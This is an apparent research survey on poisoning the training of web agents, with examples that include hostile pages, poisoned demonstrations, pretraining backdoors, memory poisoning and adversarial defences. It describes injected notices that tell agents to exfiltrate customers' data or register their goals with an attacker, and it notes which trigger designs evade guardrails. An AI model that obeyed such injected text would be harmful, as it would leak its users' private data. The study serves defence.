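V is the value of a state under the target policy, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. The 2 appears because moving probability from one state to another changes both states' probabilities. So the more the agent stands to gain from a page, the more an attacker achieves by making it harder to reach.

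### A two-state example

Suppose a shop has a results page and a product page with the right sofa. On the results page, the agent can use a filter, which leads to the product page 50% of the time, or start a free trial, which leads there 48% of the time. Otherwise it stays where it is. The product page pays a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the results page for the next task. (The numbers are invented.)

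If an action works with probability q, the agent spends an average of 1/q steps on the results page and then one on the product page. Its average reward per step is therefore 1/(1/q + 1), or q/(1 + q). This gives 0.333 for the filter and 0.324 for the trial, so the filter is better.

The owner now makes the filter work 45% of the time instead of 50%. The filter's average reward falls to 0.310, and starting the trial becomes the best action by 0.014. The probabilities change by a total of 0.10, because one fell by 0.05 and another rose by 0.05.

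An attacker who controlled the rewards could get the same margin by subtracting 0.034, the value of χ here, from the reward each time the agent used the filter. They could also subtract 0.017 from the filter's reward and add 0.017 to the trial's, which halves the largest single change. Both attacks are within the bounds of 0.009 and 0.034 in this example.

The change is small only because the two actions were almost equally good. If the filter had worked 90% of the time, the owner would have had to halve its success rate to get the same result.

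### Agents that learn as they go

The agent in the example knows the environment, whereas an agent in training discovers it by trial and error. Rakhsha and colleagues extended their results to learners with guaranteed low *regret*, which is the reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. The average regret per step of these learners shrinks towards zero, so if the attacker has made π† the best policy, the share of steps in which they depart from π† also shrinks towards zero.

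The average amount of tampering per step can also fall toward zero, provided that the attacker changes only what happens after unwanted actions. In the shop, breaking the filter works this way, because an agent that has learned to start the trial rarely uses the filter. Adding reward to the trial does not, because the attacker has to supply the extra reward at every visit. Breaking the filter also leaves little evidence in the logs from late in training, when the agent rarely uses it.

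These attacks require full knowledge of the environment. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for attackers who control the rewards of a series of learners. The attacker first replaces every reward with a coin flip. No action is then better than any other, so the learners keep trying all of them while the attacker records what each action does. With enough data, the attacker computes reward changes that would work in every environment consistent with the data and applies them to the remaining learners. As the number of learners and the length of training grow, the attacker's average loss approaches zero, as it does for an attacker with full knowledge.

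The proof assumes that the learners visit every state whatever policy they follow. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, attacked neural networks that learn by policy gradient methods, which include group-relative updates. Their attacker doesn't know the environment and can interfere in only a limited number of updates, so it picks those in which a small change would harm the policy most. The attack succeeded in several simulated environments, but the attacker could rewrite the recorded rollouts before the update, which a website owner can't do.

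### Policies an attacker cannot teach cheaply

The guarantee that reward attacks always work depends on rewards having no upper or lower limit. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that must stay between 0 and 1, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. As in the attacks above that need little manipulation, the attacker may interfere only when the agent takes an action the attacker doesn't want.

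Their counterexample has two states and two steps. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 0.25, staying in the second gives 0.6, and switching gives 1. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, which gives a total of 0.5 if the agent starts in the first state. But switching and then staying gives at least 0.6, even if the attacker cuts the reward for switching to 0, so the attacker can't make always staying the best policy.

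Secretly replacing the agent's action doesn't work alone either. If the attacker turns every switch into a stay, the agent earns 0.5 whichever it chooses, so staying is no better than switching. The attack works if the attacker both turns the switch into a stay and reports a reward of 0, which leaves the agent with 0.25. Rangi and colleagues proved that this combination can teach any target policy to any learner with near-optimal regret. The total manipulation required grows only with about the square root of the number of episodes.

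*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong et al., 2026) gives an exact test for whether an attack can succeed with little tampering relative to the length of training. It covers a larger class of environments, *linear* Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a list of features, and rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of them. If two actions share features, an attacker who lowers the reward for one may also lower it for the other. The test computes the largest margin ε* by which the attacker can make the target action best in every state the target policy visits, while leaving the target actions' own rewards unchanged and keeping the weights bounded. If ε* is positive, an attack can succeed with tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. If ε* is zero or negative, the tampering needed for any successful attack grows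 in proportion to the length of training, even against a learner with no special defences. For the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, ε* is −0.1.

The researchers tried the test on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. A neural network first learned features that made each task approximately linear. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the agent learned the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted that an attack would fail, the agent failed to learn the policy in 88% to 93% of cases. The same task could pass the test with one set of learned features and fail it with another, so vulnerability depended partly on how the agent represented its surroundings.

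All of these attackers can alter rewards or the agent's actions. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls only the behaviour of another agent in the same environment. In the paper's smallest example, the learner earns 1 for matching the other agent's choice of A or B, 0 for a mismatch, and r for doing nothing. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing. Its best strategy is to make the other agent choose A or B at random with equal probability, which lowers the learner's expected reward for guessing to 0.5, so the attack works only if r exceeds 0.5 by the required margin. In general, deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

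### An attack through ordinary play

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a developer's agent by supplying a trained opponent that the developer downloads for the agent to practise against. The opponent makes only legal moves and can't tamper with the agent's rewards, observations or weights.

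Most of the time, the opponent plays to win. Occasionally it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. If the agent then also does nothing for four steps, the opponent plays badly on purpose for a while, so the agent scores more points. Otherwise the opponent goes back to playing normally. The agent gradually learns that doing nothing after the trigger earns more points. Later, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it to win.

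The researchers tested this in three Atari games, with a trigger rate of 3%. The table gives scores for networks with long-term memory, trained with one of the two learning algorithms they used.

| Game | Trigger works, network without long-term memory | Trigger works, network with long-term memory | Agent's score, no triggers | Agent's score, triggers in 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
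| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

The often-quoted success rate above 90% is therefore the best case. Memory probably helps the attack because the reward for freezing arrives some time after the trigger. The 3% also understates the opponent's influence, since it includes only the triggers and not the bad play that follows.

Liu and colleagues report that training curves with and without the attack looked alike, but the attack had some side effects. In Pong, a network without long-term memory averaged 15.3 against a normal opponent after the attack and 18.9 without it. Further training against normal opponents removed little of the backdoor. In Surround, the trigger still worked 69.5% of the time after 128,000 more steps.

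### How far this applies to live websites

A shop's owner is more like the opponent in these games than the attacker in the reward theorems. The owner decides what follows each click but usually doesn't set the reward, so no theorem guarantees that they can teach a given policy. If their pages can deceive the judge, they influence both transitions and rewards, a combination that works even when rewards are bounded. The owner may also need only one click on one page, whereas the attackers in the theory prescribe an action for every state, or at least every state the target policy visits.

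The impossibility results give a trainer little protection. They mostly show that an attacker can't succeed by changing things only rarely. The operator of a site that receives 245 rollouts can alter its pages in all of them at almost no expense. In the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, an attacker who also raised the reward for staying in the first state to 1 would succeed, but would have to raise it in every episode.

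The small changes that rate best in the theory are probably too small to work in live-web training. In the sofa example, the trial works 48% of the time and the broken filter 45%. An agent would have to try each about 2,200 times for the difference in success rates to reach twice its standard error. By the same measure, roughly five tries of each are enough to tell 60% from 10%. An owner with a few hundred visits therefore has to make large changes, which are easier to notice.

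The low-regret guarantees also assume a learner that keeps exploring until it finds the best policy. A language model starts training with strong habits and may never try the attacker's action, so the theorems probably overstate the danger for actions that a capable model almost never takes. For actions the model already takes occasionally, the theory supports the earlier conclusion that an attacker can succeed just by breaking the honest path.

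The effect on other websites is harder to derive. Many of the proofs treat each state separately, as if the agent kept a table with one row per page. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers attackers who replace an agent's actions, is explicitly limited to this case. With such a table, what the agent learns at one shop doesn't affect what it does at another. A language model uses the same weights for every page, so training on one page can change its behaviour on others. The linear test accounts for some of this sharing, but it assumes fixed features, while a language model's features change as it trains. The Atari experiments show that an attack can still work when weights are shared, even if the agent also practises against other opponents, but those networks were small and trained from scratch.

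## Experiments on poisoned pages in collected demonstrations

Many web agents learn from recordings of another agent before, or instead of, learning from reward. OpenWebRL's model first imitated 412 such recordings, and BrowserForge's model learned only from recordings, made by an agent on more than 200,000 live websites. If the agent that makes the recordings (the *teacher*) obeys a hostile page, the model that copies it (the *student*) may learn to obey such pages too.

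In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the poisoning of collected demonstrations on two benchmarks. Their attacker can change some of the pages or tools the teacher uses while recording demonstrations, but cannot access the dataset, the training software or the student. In both tests, the attacker wants the agent to send private information to an outside server.

### How the teacher's recordings became poisoned

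The first benchmark, tau-Bench, simulates customer service. The agent looks up accounts and changes orders by calling tools, while a language model plays the customer. The attacker controls one of the tools, whose output contains an instruction, presented as a compliance rule, to send the customer's personal details to a remote server before doing anything else. The teacher obeys and then continues with the customer's request. Of about 4,000 recorded conversations, 200 (5%) were poisoned this way.

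For the second benchmark, the self-hosted websites of WebArena, the researchers recorded demonstrations with NNetNav, a method in which nobody writes the tasks in advance. Llama-3.1-70B runs hundreds of explorer agents, each with a different assigned personality, that browse the sites. Every four steps, up to a limit of 40, the same model reads a summary of what an explorer has done and generates a goal that would explain it. It then scores how well the recording fits that goal, and only recordings with high scores enter the dataset.

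The attacker's pages contained a notice that was hidden from people but present in the text version of the page that the agent reads. According to the notice, AI agents had to register their goal at another address before they could use the site. An explorer that followed the notice sent its goal to the attacker. The recording then had to pass both the labelling model and the scoring model to reach the student. Boisvert and colleagues regard this as a difficult hurdle, but the models checked whether the steps made sense together, not whether they were part of an attack, and registering before browsing can look sensible.

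The finished dataset had about 54,000 samples, of which 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned. Each sample is one observation and the action that followed, whereas a sample in tau-Bench is a whole conversation. The 2.3% is a share of the finished dataset, so it doesn't show how many pages an attacker would have to control.

### What the students learned

After training, the researchers put the same injected text in front of the students and counted how often they carried out the attacker's action.

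| | tau-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Poisoned share of training data | 5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success rate before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success rate after training | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success rate before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success rate after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The students sometimes obeyed the text even before training, as with any prompt injection, and training made them obey it nearly always. Two guardrail models, which check an agent's inputs and actions as it works and stop the task if they detect something harmful, made little difference. The attack still succeeded every time in tau-Bench and in 85% and 93% of WebArena tasks.

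The comparison with the untrained student probably overstates the poison's effect somewhat. The WebArena student could complete hardly any tasks before training, so some of the increase may come from learning to use the browser and its commands. A student trained on clean recordings and then shown the injected text would be a better baseline.

The experiment also has limits that matter for live-web training. The students learned by imitation, not from rewards for their own actions. Both environments were benchmarks, and the researchers chose where the injected text appeared. Because that text was also the trigger, the results show that a hostile page can make a model far more obedient to one particular text, but not that it can plant a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. An attacker would have to show the agent the same text again later, which is easy for a website's owner if the agent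 returns. The WebArena notice was hidden in the page's text version, so an agent that works mainly from screenshots, like OpenWebRL's, would not see it in that form.

### How many poisoned samples are enough

Boisvert and colleagues also added poisoned samples directly to the training data to find out how few were needed. For the web, they copied clean samples, hid a harmless-looking passage about website accessibility in the page and replaced the agent's action with one that leaked the user's goal. The student learned to leak the goal when it saw the passage. With 454 such samples, 1% of the data, the attack success rate was 99.1%. The smallest number of samples that had any effect was 225.

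In tau-Bench, 40 poisoned conversations had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97.1%. This jump suggests that the exact threshold depends on details of the training run. The threshold also depends on the model. With 200 poisoned conversations, a 3B student performed the attacker's action in 47% of cases, while 7B, 14B and 32B students did so in more than 99%.

The behaviour also spread to a different kind of task. When students trained on poisoned retail conversations were tested on airline bookings with the trigger present, the 7B student leaked data in 82% of cases and the 3B student in 1%.

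Triggers made of meaningless text were much harder to learn. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger of 100 tokens of random-looking identifiers worked 8.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for an ordinary passage of the same length. Raising the poisoned share to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but reduced the student's task success from 21.6% to 11.4%. The same change raised the success rate of a 500-token random trigger from 0.6% to 67.9%. An attacker would therefore do better with ordinary prose, which is also less conspicuous.

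These numbers suggest that the owner of one average website would have trouble poisoning a small, carefully chosen set of demonstrations. OpenWebRL's 412 demonstrations came from 70 websites, so the average site supplied about six, or 1.4% of the total. In tau-Bench, 80 poisoned conversations (2%) were barely enough to have any effect. It is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more, and a rollout on a hostile site can contain several poisoned steps. Someone who controls a script on many sites would have a much better chance, as would the owner of a site that supplies a large part of the demonstrations.

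### Screening the recordings

A developer can check recordings for attacks before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models over the data from the poisoned environments. A detection counted only if the guardrail flagged the right part of the recording.

| Guardrail | Poisoned web samples caught | Clean web samples flagged | Poisoned tau-Bench samples caught | Clean tau-Bench samples flagged |
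|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

The best of them, AprielGuard, would miss 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples by the researchers' count (its rounded detection rate of 69.3% implies about 381). That is more than the 225 samples that had some effect in the direct test, but fewer than the 454 that gave a success rate of 99.1%. The researchers infer from these counts that the attack would survive screening. Since the direct test also used a different trigger, only training a student on the screened data would show how well the attack still works.

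In tau-Bench, removing everything flagged by GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the strictest guardrail, would raise the poisoned share of the data from 5% to nearly 8%. The guardrail reacted to the addresses and card numbers that customer service conversations normally contain, so it flagged half of the clean data and missed most of the injected instructions. The filtered data would contain 158 poisoned conversations and about 1,900 clean ones.

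Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing, and the researchers suspect that the injected instructions also worked on them. The guardrails caught at most 7.8% of the directly poisoned data, which contained no injected instructions.

Lai and colleagues had similar trouble in their experiment with the attacker's server. Llama Guard 3, another guardrail, flagged 13 of 409 sampled training rollouts, but none of the 13 contained a call to the server. A language model told to look for unauthorised outside requests flagged 22 rollouts, one of them correctly. The calls looked like normal tool use. The researchers think a person looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have noticed them.

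A simpler check, listing every outside address in the recordings, may work better for some attacks. In both of Boisvert and colleagues' environments, the attacker's action sent data to an address unrelated to the task, so a developer could find the action from such a list without understanding the text that caused it. The check would not help against a shop that persuades agents to start a free trial on its own website.

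### Why task scores looked normal

The poisoned students completed more tasks than before training because nearly all of their training data was good. On tau-Bench, the same 7B model completed 41.7% of tasks after training on clean recordings and 43.8% after training on recordings from the poisoned environment. The difference is within the margin of error, so a developer who looked only at the score would think the training had succeeded.

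The attack also barely interfered with the user's task. The agent sent the data in one extra step and then continued the task, and the benchmark checked only the result. The researchers also tried a more disruptive attack, in which the agent had to go to the attacker's website when it saw the trigger. This worked 69% of the time, but task success was only 5%, so a developer would notice the attack if the trigger appeared in a test. If the trigger appears only on the attacker's pages, ordinary tests would miss this attack too.

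Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. The researchers further trained student models whose original training data was heavily poisoned (50% in tau-Bench and 25% in WebArena), using thousands of clean samples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in tau-Bench and at 100% in WebArena. A method that checks for suspicious changes in a model's weights flagged every triggered case, but it also flagged 97% of clean tau-Bench tasks and all clean WebArena samples.

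A 2026 revision of the paper adds reinforcement learning. The researchers started with a tau-Bench student that had 5% of its training data directly poisoned, and trained it with group-relative updates on 200 clean retail tasks. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task. After three passes through the tasks, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

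The update rule explains this result. The trigger never appeared in these 200 tasks, so the agent had no occasion to leak data and the reward couldn't discourage it. Even with the trigger present, an action that doesn't change task success has an average advantage of zero. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the unwanted action led to correct answers.

### What a reward would change

Keeping only successful recordings would probably not stop the attack, since the teacher can leak data and still complete the task. The clean conversations in the direct tau-Bench test had already passed such a filter. OpenWebRL recorded four attempts at each task and preferred the shortest successful one. This might help a little more, because an attempt that ignored the injected text would usually be a step shorter than one that obeyed it. It would not help if the teacher obeyed the text in all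 four attempts.

In online reinforcement learning, the student must first try the attacker's action itself, and the reward then determines whether the action becomes more common. The first step would have been easy in these experiments, because a student that obeys in 17% of attempts would do so at least once in 77% of groups of eight attempts, and one that obeys in 41% would do so in 98% of groups.

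The attack on imitation works if the text persuades the teacher, but an attack on online training also needs obedience to raise the reward. This second condition would not have been met if leaking the data made no difference to the task. A site's owner could change that by making the false notice true, so that the page stayed empty until the agent registered its goal. Obedient attempts would then succeed more often than the others, and the update would reinforce registering. Since the student already obeyed 41% of the time, p(1 − p) would be 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, so the behaviour could become more common almost immediately.

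Reinforcement learning can also train agents to resist injected text. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents on a simulated web in which an adversary adapted its injected text to the agent. Average task success rose from 48.1% to 57.5% under injection and from 74.9% to 81.3% on clean pages. Much of the gain under injection was general improvement, because a first stage of training aimed at capability had already raised the average to 54.3%. The trainer ran both the adversary and the simulation. On a live website, the owner can make agents succeed when they obey injected text, and the same kind of training might then teach them to obey.

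Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding individual steps instead of only the outcome, so that a leak counts against the agent even when the task succeeds. This requires a judge that detects the leak, and the guardrail results suggest that current models would often miss it.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining data

The closest comparison in which attackers need no access to the developer's systems is the poisoning of web text used for pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They mixed poisoned documents into the web text but kept all later training clean. The poisoned documents were meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever it saw a trigger.

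The researchers wrote the poison in two forms. *Demonstrations* were made-up conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the command. *Declarations* were ordinary documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that presented the link between the trigger and the command as fact. Declarations worked much better. For a 4B model with its most effective trigger, they led to an attack in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a copied conversational pattern more easily than a link the model learned as fact.

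The attack's 92.7% success rate is for 32 attempts. In a single attempt, it succeeded 50.9% of the time. The result also depends on the trigger.

| Trigger (4B model, declarations) | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| File path containing a particular company's name | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string of characters in injected text | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a plausible step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had excluded any request to download or install something. The table therefore compares different situations as well as different triggers. The lower row is closer to the case of an attacker who wants to place a trigger on a web page.

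Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after imitation training, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. Without a trigger, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability. Larger models were more vulnerable, with a rate of 13.1% for the 0.6B model and 51.9% for the 1.7B model, although the 1.7B model's rate ranged from 24% to 84% across three training runs.

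The poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the 4B model still ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests, though this result comes from a single training run. The researchers put the documents into the text themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would survive a developer's collection and filtering.

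Hu and colleagues tested the whole path from poisoned text to a finished agent's action, and the backdoor remained after a stage of reinforcement learning. But the model learned the backdoor by predicting the attacker's documents. In live-web training, the loss mask excludes web pages, so the model can't learn a rule in the same way from a page that only states it.

### No end-to-end test on live pages

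No published experiment found as of early December 2026 shows an outsider's web page poisoning a language-model agent's online reinforcement learning from start to finish. The closest experiments each lack at least one part of such an attack.

| Experiment | What the attacker supplied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | Text on pages and in tool output | The student learned from a teacher's recordings, not from reward on hostile pages |
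| Lai and colleagues | Poisoned demonstrations and a server that answered during training | The attacker needed the demonstrations as well as the server |
| Guo and colleagues | About 200 training tasks | The attacker needed access to the training set |
| Liu and colleagues | An opponent in Atari games | The agent was not a language model and used no web pages |
| Hu and colleagues | Documents in pretraining text | The reinforcement learning itself was clean |

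*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that group-relative training with fixed reward rules is essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because it uses no outside preference labels. This doesn't settle whether such training is safe on live websites, where outsiders supply what the agent observes and often what the judge sees. The paper also mentions a successful attack on group-relative training in a decentralised system, where untrusted computers generated some of the attempts. A website's owner can't submit attempts but can influence which ones succeed.

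Some of the Qwen Team's coding agents found fixes on public websites, which is evidence that public material can change what an agent learns online. However, nobody had published those fixes to influence the agents, and the result doesn't show that an attacker could choose the behaviour an agent learns.

Separate studies have demonstrated the two halves of a possible attack. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a hostile page can put poisoned demonstrations into a dataset, and Lai and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour that is almost invisible after training on such demonstrations. In the version with a trigger phrase, nine poisoned examples were enough for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30 for Qwen3-8B. The 40 conversations that had no measurable effect in tau-Bench might therefore still matter if later training rewarded the attacker's action. But amplification failed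 in Lai and colleagues' run with a lower share of poisoned examples.

Researchers could test the online attack safely on self-hosted websites. They could alter one shopping site so that an unwanted action raises the success rate, train one agent with the altered site and another with the original, and compare how both behave on shopping sites they have never visited. To resemble a real attack, the altered site should receive no larger share of the run's rollouts than an outsider could expect. By the earlier estimates, that share is about 0.5% for a small site and 2.5% for one of the most popular sites.

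## How poisoning in training differs from prompt injection in use

A hostile page can attack an agent during training or while the agent works for a user. Poisoned memory falls between these two cases. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and text from a page can end up in those notes and influence later tasks, although the model's weights stay the same.

| | Prompt injection in use | Poisoned memory | Poisoning in training |
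|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | A page that a user's agent reads | A page that an agent with memory reads | A page that the agent, or a teacher it copies, visits during training |
| When the content must be online | During the user's task | During one earlier task | During training (a backdoor also needs its trigger later) |
| What makes the attack work | The agent obeys or believes the page | The memory system stores the text and retrieves it later | The unwanted action earns more reward, or a student copies it |
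| Victims | The agent's user | The same user, in later tasks | Potentially every user of the model |
| How long the effect lasts | Usually one task | Until someone deletes the entries or newer ones crowd them out | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Whether removing the page helps | Yes, for later visitors | Not if the text is already in memory | Only for training still to come |
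| What evidence remains | The session log, and perhaps the page | The stored entries, which people can read | Training logs, if the developer kept them |

A shop owner who poisons training can take the hostile page down before the developer releases the model. The people affected later may never have visited the shop, so blocking its address doesn't help them. The developer has to notice the behaviour and either train it away or return to an earlier version of the model. Further training on clean data may not be enough, since it left the backdoors studied by Boisvert and colleagues almost intact.

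Poisoning in training is also harder to trace. After a prompt injection, the session log contains the hostile text shortly before the unwanted action. A habit learned in training comes from many small updates, and the weights contain no readable record of the page that caused it. In a run like OpenWebRL's, the developer would have to connect the habit to perhaps 245 rollouts out of 54,000.

Prompt injection gives the attacker faster feedback. They can see the same day whether an agent handed over any data and adjust the text. Someone who poisons training may wait months for the finished model and still not know whether their page had any effect. Prompt injection is probably the better method for stealing one user's data. Poisoning suits an attacker who wants a lasting effect on many users, such as making the agent favor a brand.

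### Poisoned memory

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long a single poisoned observation keeps affecting an agent with memory. They built 155 sequences of tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark that covers office work, travel, banking and messaging. The agent starts each task with an empty context, to which a memory system adds stored entries that match the request. After the task, the system stores new entries. The researchers added hostile text to only one tool result, in the first task. Such an attack might use an email to plant a false preference for forwarding invoices to a certain address.

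They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. A language model refined the hostile text for each system, using the results of practice runs. The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one area of work.

| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the first task | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined text | Sequences with at least one later attack, refined text |
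|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

With every memory system, the refined text succeeded less often in first tasks (4% to 26%) than in later ones. Someone who checked only the session in which the agent read the text would therefore miss many of the attacks.

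Deleting the original entry may not be enough either. If the agent obeys the text, its record of that task can become another poisoned entry. With A-MEM and the refined text, 13% of the retrievals that contained poison returned only these later entries, and another 50% returned both the original and later entries.

Memory poisoning can wear off through ordinary use, however. In longer sequences that mixed all four areas, the effect faded over time in four of the five systems, but in Letta it continued to affect about 15% of tasks. When the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations, the poisoned text affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, mainly because the system could retrieve other entries instead. An operator can also empty the memory, but this deletes its useful notes too. Developers have no comparably simple way to remove a learned behaviour from a model's weights. If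 they train a model on saved sessions from agents with poisoned memories, that training could also put the behaviour into the weights.

### Why an injected page can harm or harden an agent

If a page in training contains an instruction for agents to enter the user's password, the effect on the agent depends on how much reward it gets for obeying the instruction compared with ignoring it.

| What the reward depends on | Average effect of training |
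|---|---|
| Only the task, and obeying makes no difference to it | None |
| Only the task, and the page works only for agents that obey | The agent obeys more often |
| The task, with a penalty for entering the password | The agent obeys less often |

The notice can be identical in all three cases. In the second, the site's owner has set up the site so that the agent is rewarded for obeying the notice, much as the furniture shop's owner did by breaking the honest way to do the task. In the third, the trainer penalizes obedience, so the hostile page becomes useful practice.

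### Training agents to resist injected pages

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, used such a penalty to train a web agent, Gemma-3-12B. Before every step, an attacker model added content to the page to make the agent reveal invented personal data, such as a password. The added content appeared in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page. A 27B model without this training leaked data in 34.4% of attempts when only the screenshot was altered, compared with 24.1% when only the accessibility tree was.

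Training has three stages. The agent first imitates the larger model's successful attempts. Next, the researchers take correct steps from clean pages and add an attack to each page. A model that sees both versions of the page writes reasoning that sticks to the task and doesn't mention the attack, and the agent learns to produce this reasoning and the original action. In the last stage, the agent and the attacker train against each other using group-relative updates, with 16 attempts per task.

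In that stage, the agent gets +1 if it completes the task without leaking data, and −1 if it leaks data or fails. If it completes a share q of the tasks in which it doesn't leak, avoiding a leak raises its average reward by 2q. An agent that always fails would learn nothing about leaks, because every attempt would earn −1. The researchers used only tasks that the agent completed more than 20% of the time when there was no attacker.

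The agent was tested on small web exercises it had not seen (MiniWob++) and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted websites. The attacker was the 27B model.

| Agent | Data leaked, MiniWob++ | Tasks completed, MiniWob++ | Data leaked, VisualWebArena | Tasks completed, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Untrained, with security instructions | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
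| Trained | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Trained, with security instructions | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

On VisualWebArena, most of the reduction in leaks came from reinforcement learning, since the leak rate was still 36.7% after the first two stages. The increase in completed tasks is within the margin of error on VisualWebArena but clear on MiniWob++. The trained agent still leaked data in about a fifth of the VisualWebArena tasks. Written security instructions alone prevented more leaks, but Liu and colleagues found that the instructions made the agent too cautious to act. Another drawback of the method is that the agent and attacker share weights, so the finished model has also practised writing attacks. An agent that has learned not to mention attacks also may not warn its user about them.

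*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without injected content to test whether the injected content is necessary or any reinforcement learning would help. The agents use software tools rather than a browser. The reward is the agent's score on the user's task minus its score on the attacker's task, so an agent that completes both earns 0, the same as one that does nothing. The table shows how often the attacker's task succeeded.

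| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Trained in clean environments | Trained with injected content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ToolHazard-Bench | 25.1% | 32.4% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | 14.2% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolHazard-Bench | 36.1% | 19.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo | 29.2% | 27.1% | 18.3% |

On one benchmark, clean training, which contained no injected content, made the 4B model easier to hijack but the 8B model much harder to hijack. Training with injected content lowered the hijacking rate in every case, and both models also completed more of the users' tasks. Preparing this training cost only about $0.59 in model fees for each artificial environment and $0.05 for each attack. But its advantage over clean training was small against unfamiliar kinds of attack. When Mou and colleagues trained the 8B model on three kinds of injection and tested it on three others,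 the attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 28.8% after clean training and 37.2% before any training.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that training web agents to complete tasks doesn't by itself make them safer. Averaged over the test conditions, an agent trained only on task success leaked data 19% of the time, the same as the untrained model, while an agent trained against an evolving attacker leaked data 12% of the time. The second agent trained against earlier versions of the attacker as well as the latest one, so that it wouldn't forget how to resist old attacks. With this training, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-14B, which was already hard to attack, fell only from 1.6% to 1.4% on AgentDojo.

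In all three studies, the trainers control the attack, so they know which action to penalise. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which programs check whether the agent ignored the injected instructions and still solved its task. A trainer who sends an agent to a stranger's website doesn't know what the stranger wants the agent to do.

### Search agents that believe repeated claims

A page can also mislead an agent with a false statement instead of an instruction. In *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues studied what happens when several pages repeat the same false claim. Their agents answer questions by searching 21 million passages from Wikipedia, with up to four searches and three passages per search. Each question needs facts from more than one article. The researchers left the passage known to contain the answer in place and added reworded copies of a short claim giving a plausible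 wrong answer.

Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had got right, across seven agents trained by reinforcement learning and five untrained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models did no better. The 32B model followed the copies in 63% of cases and the 7B model in 61%. Search-R1, trained from the 7B model on clean pages, followed them in 66%.

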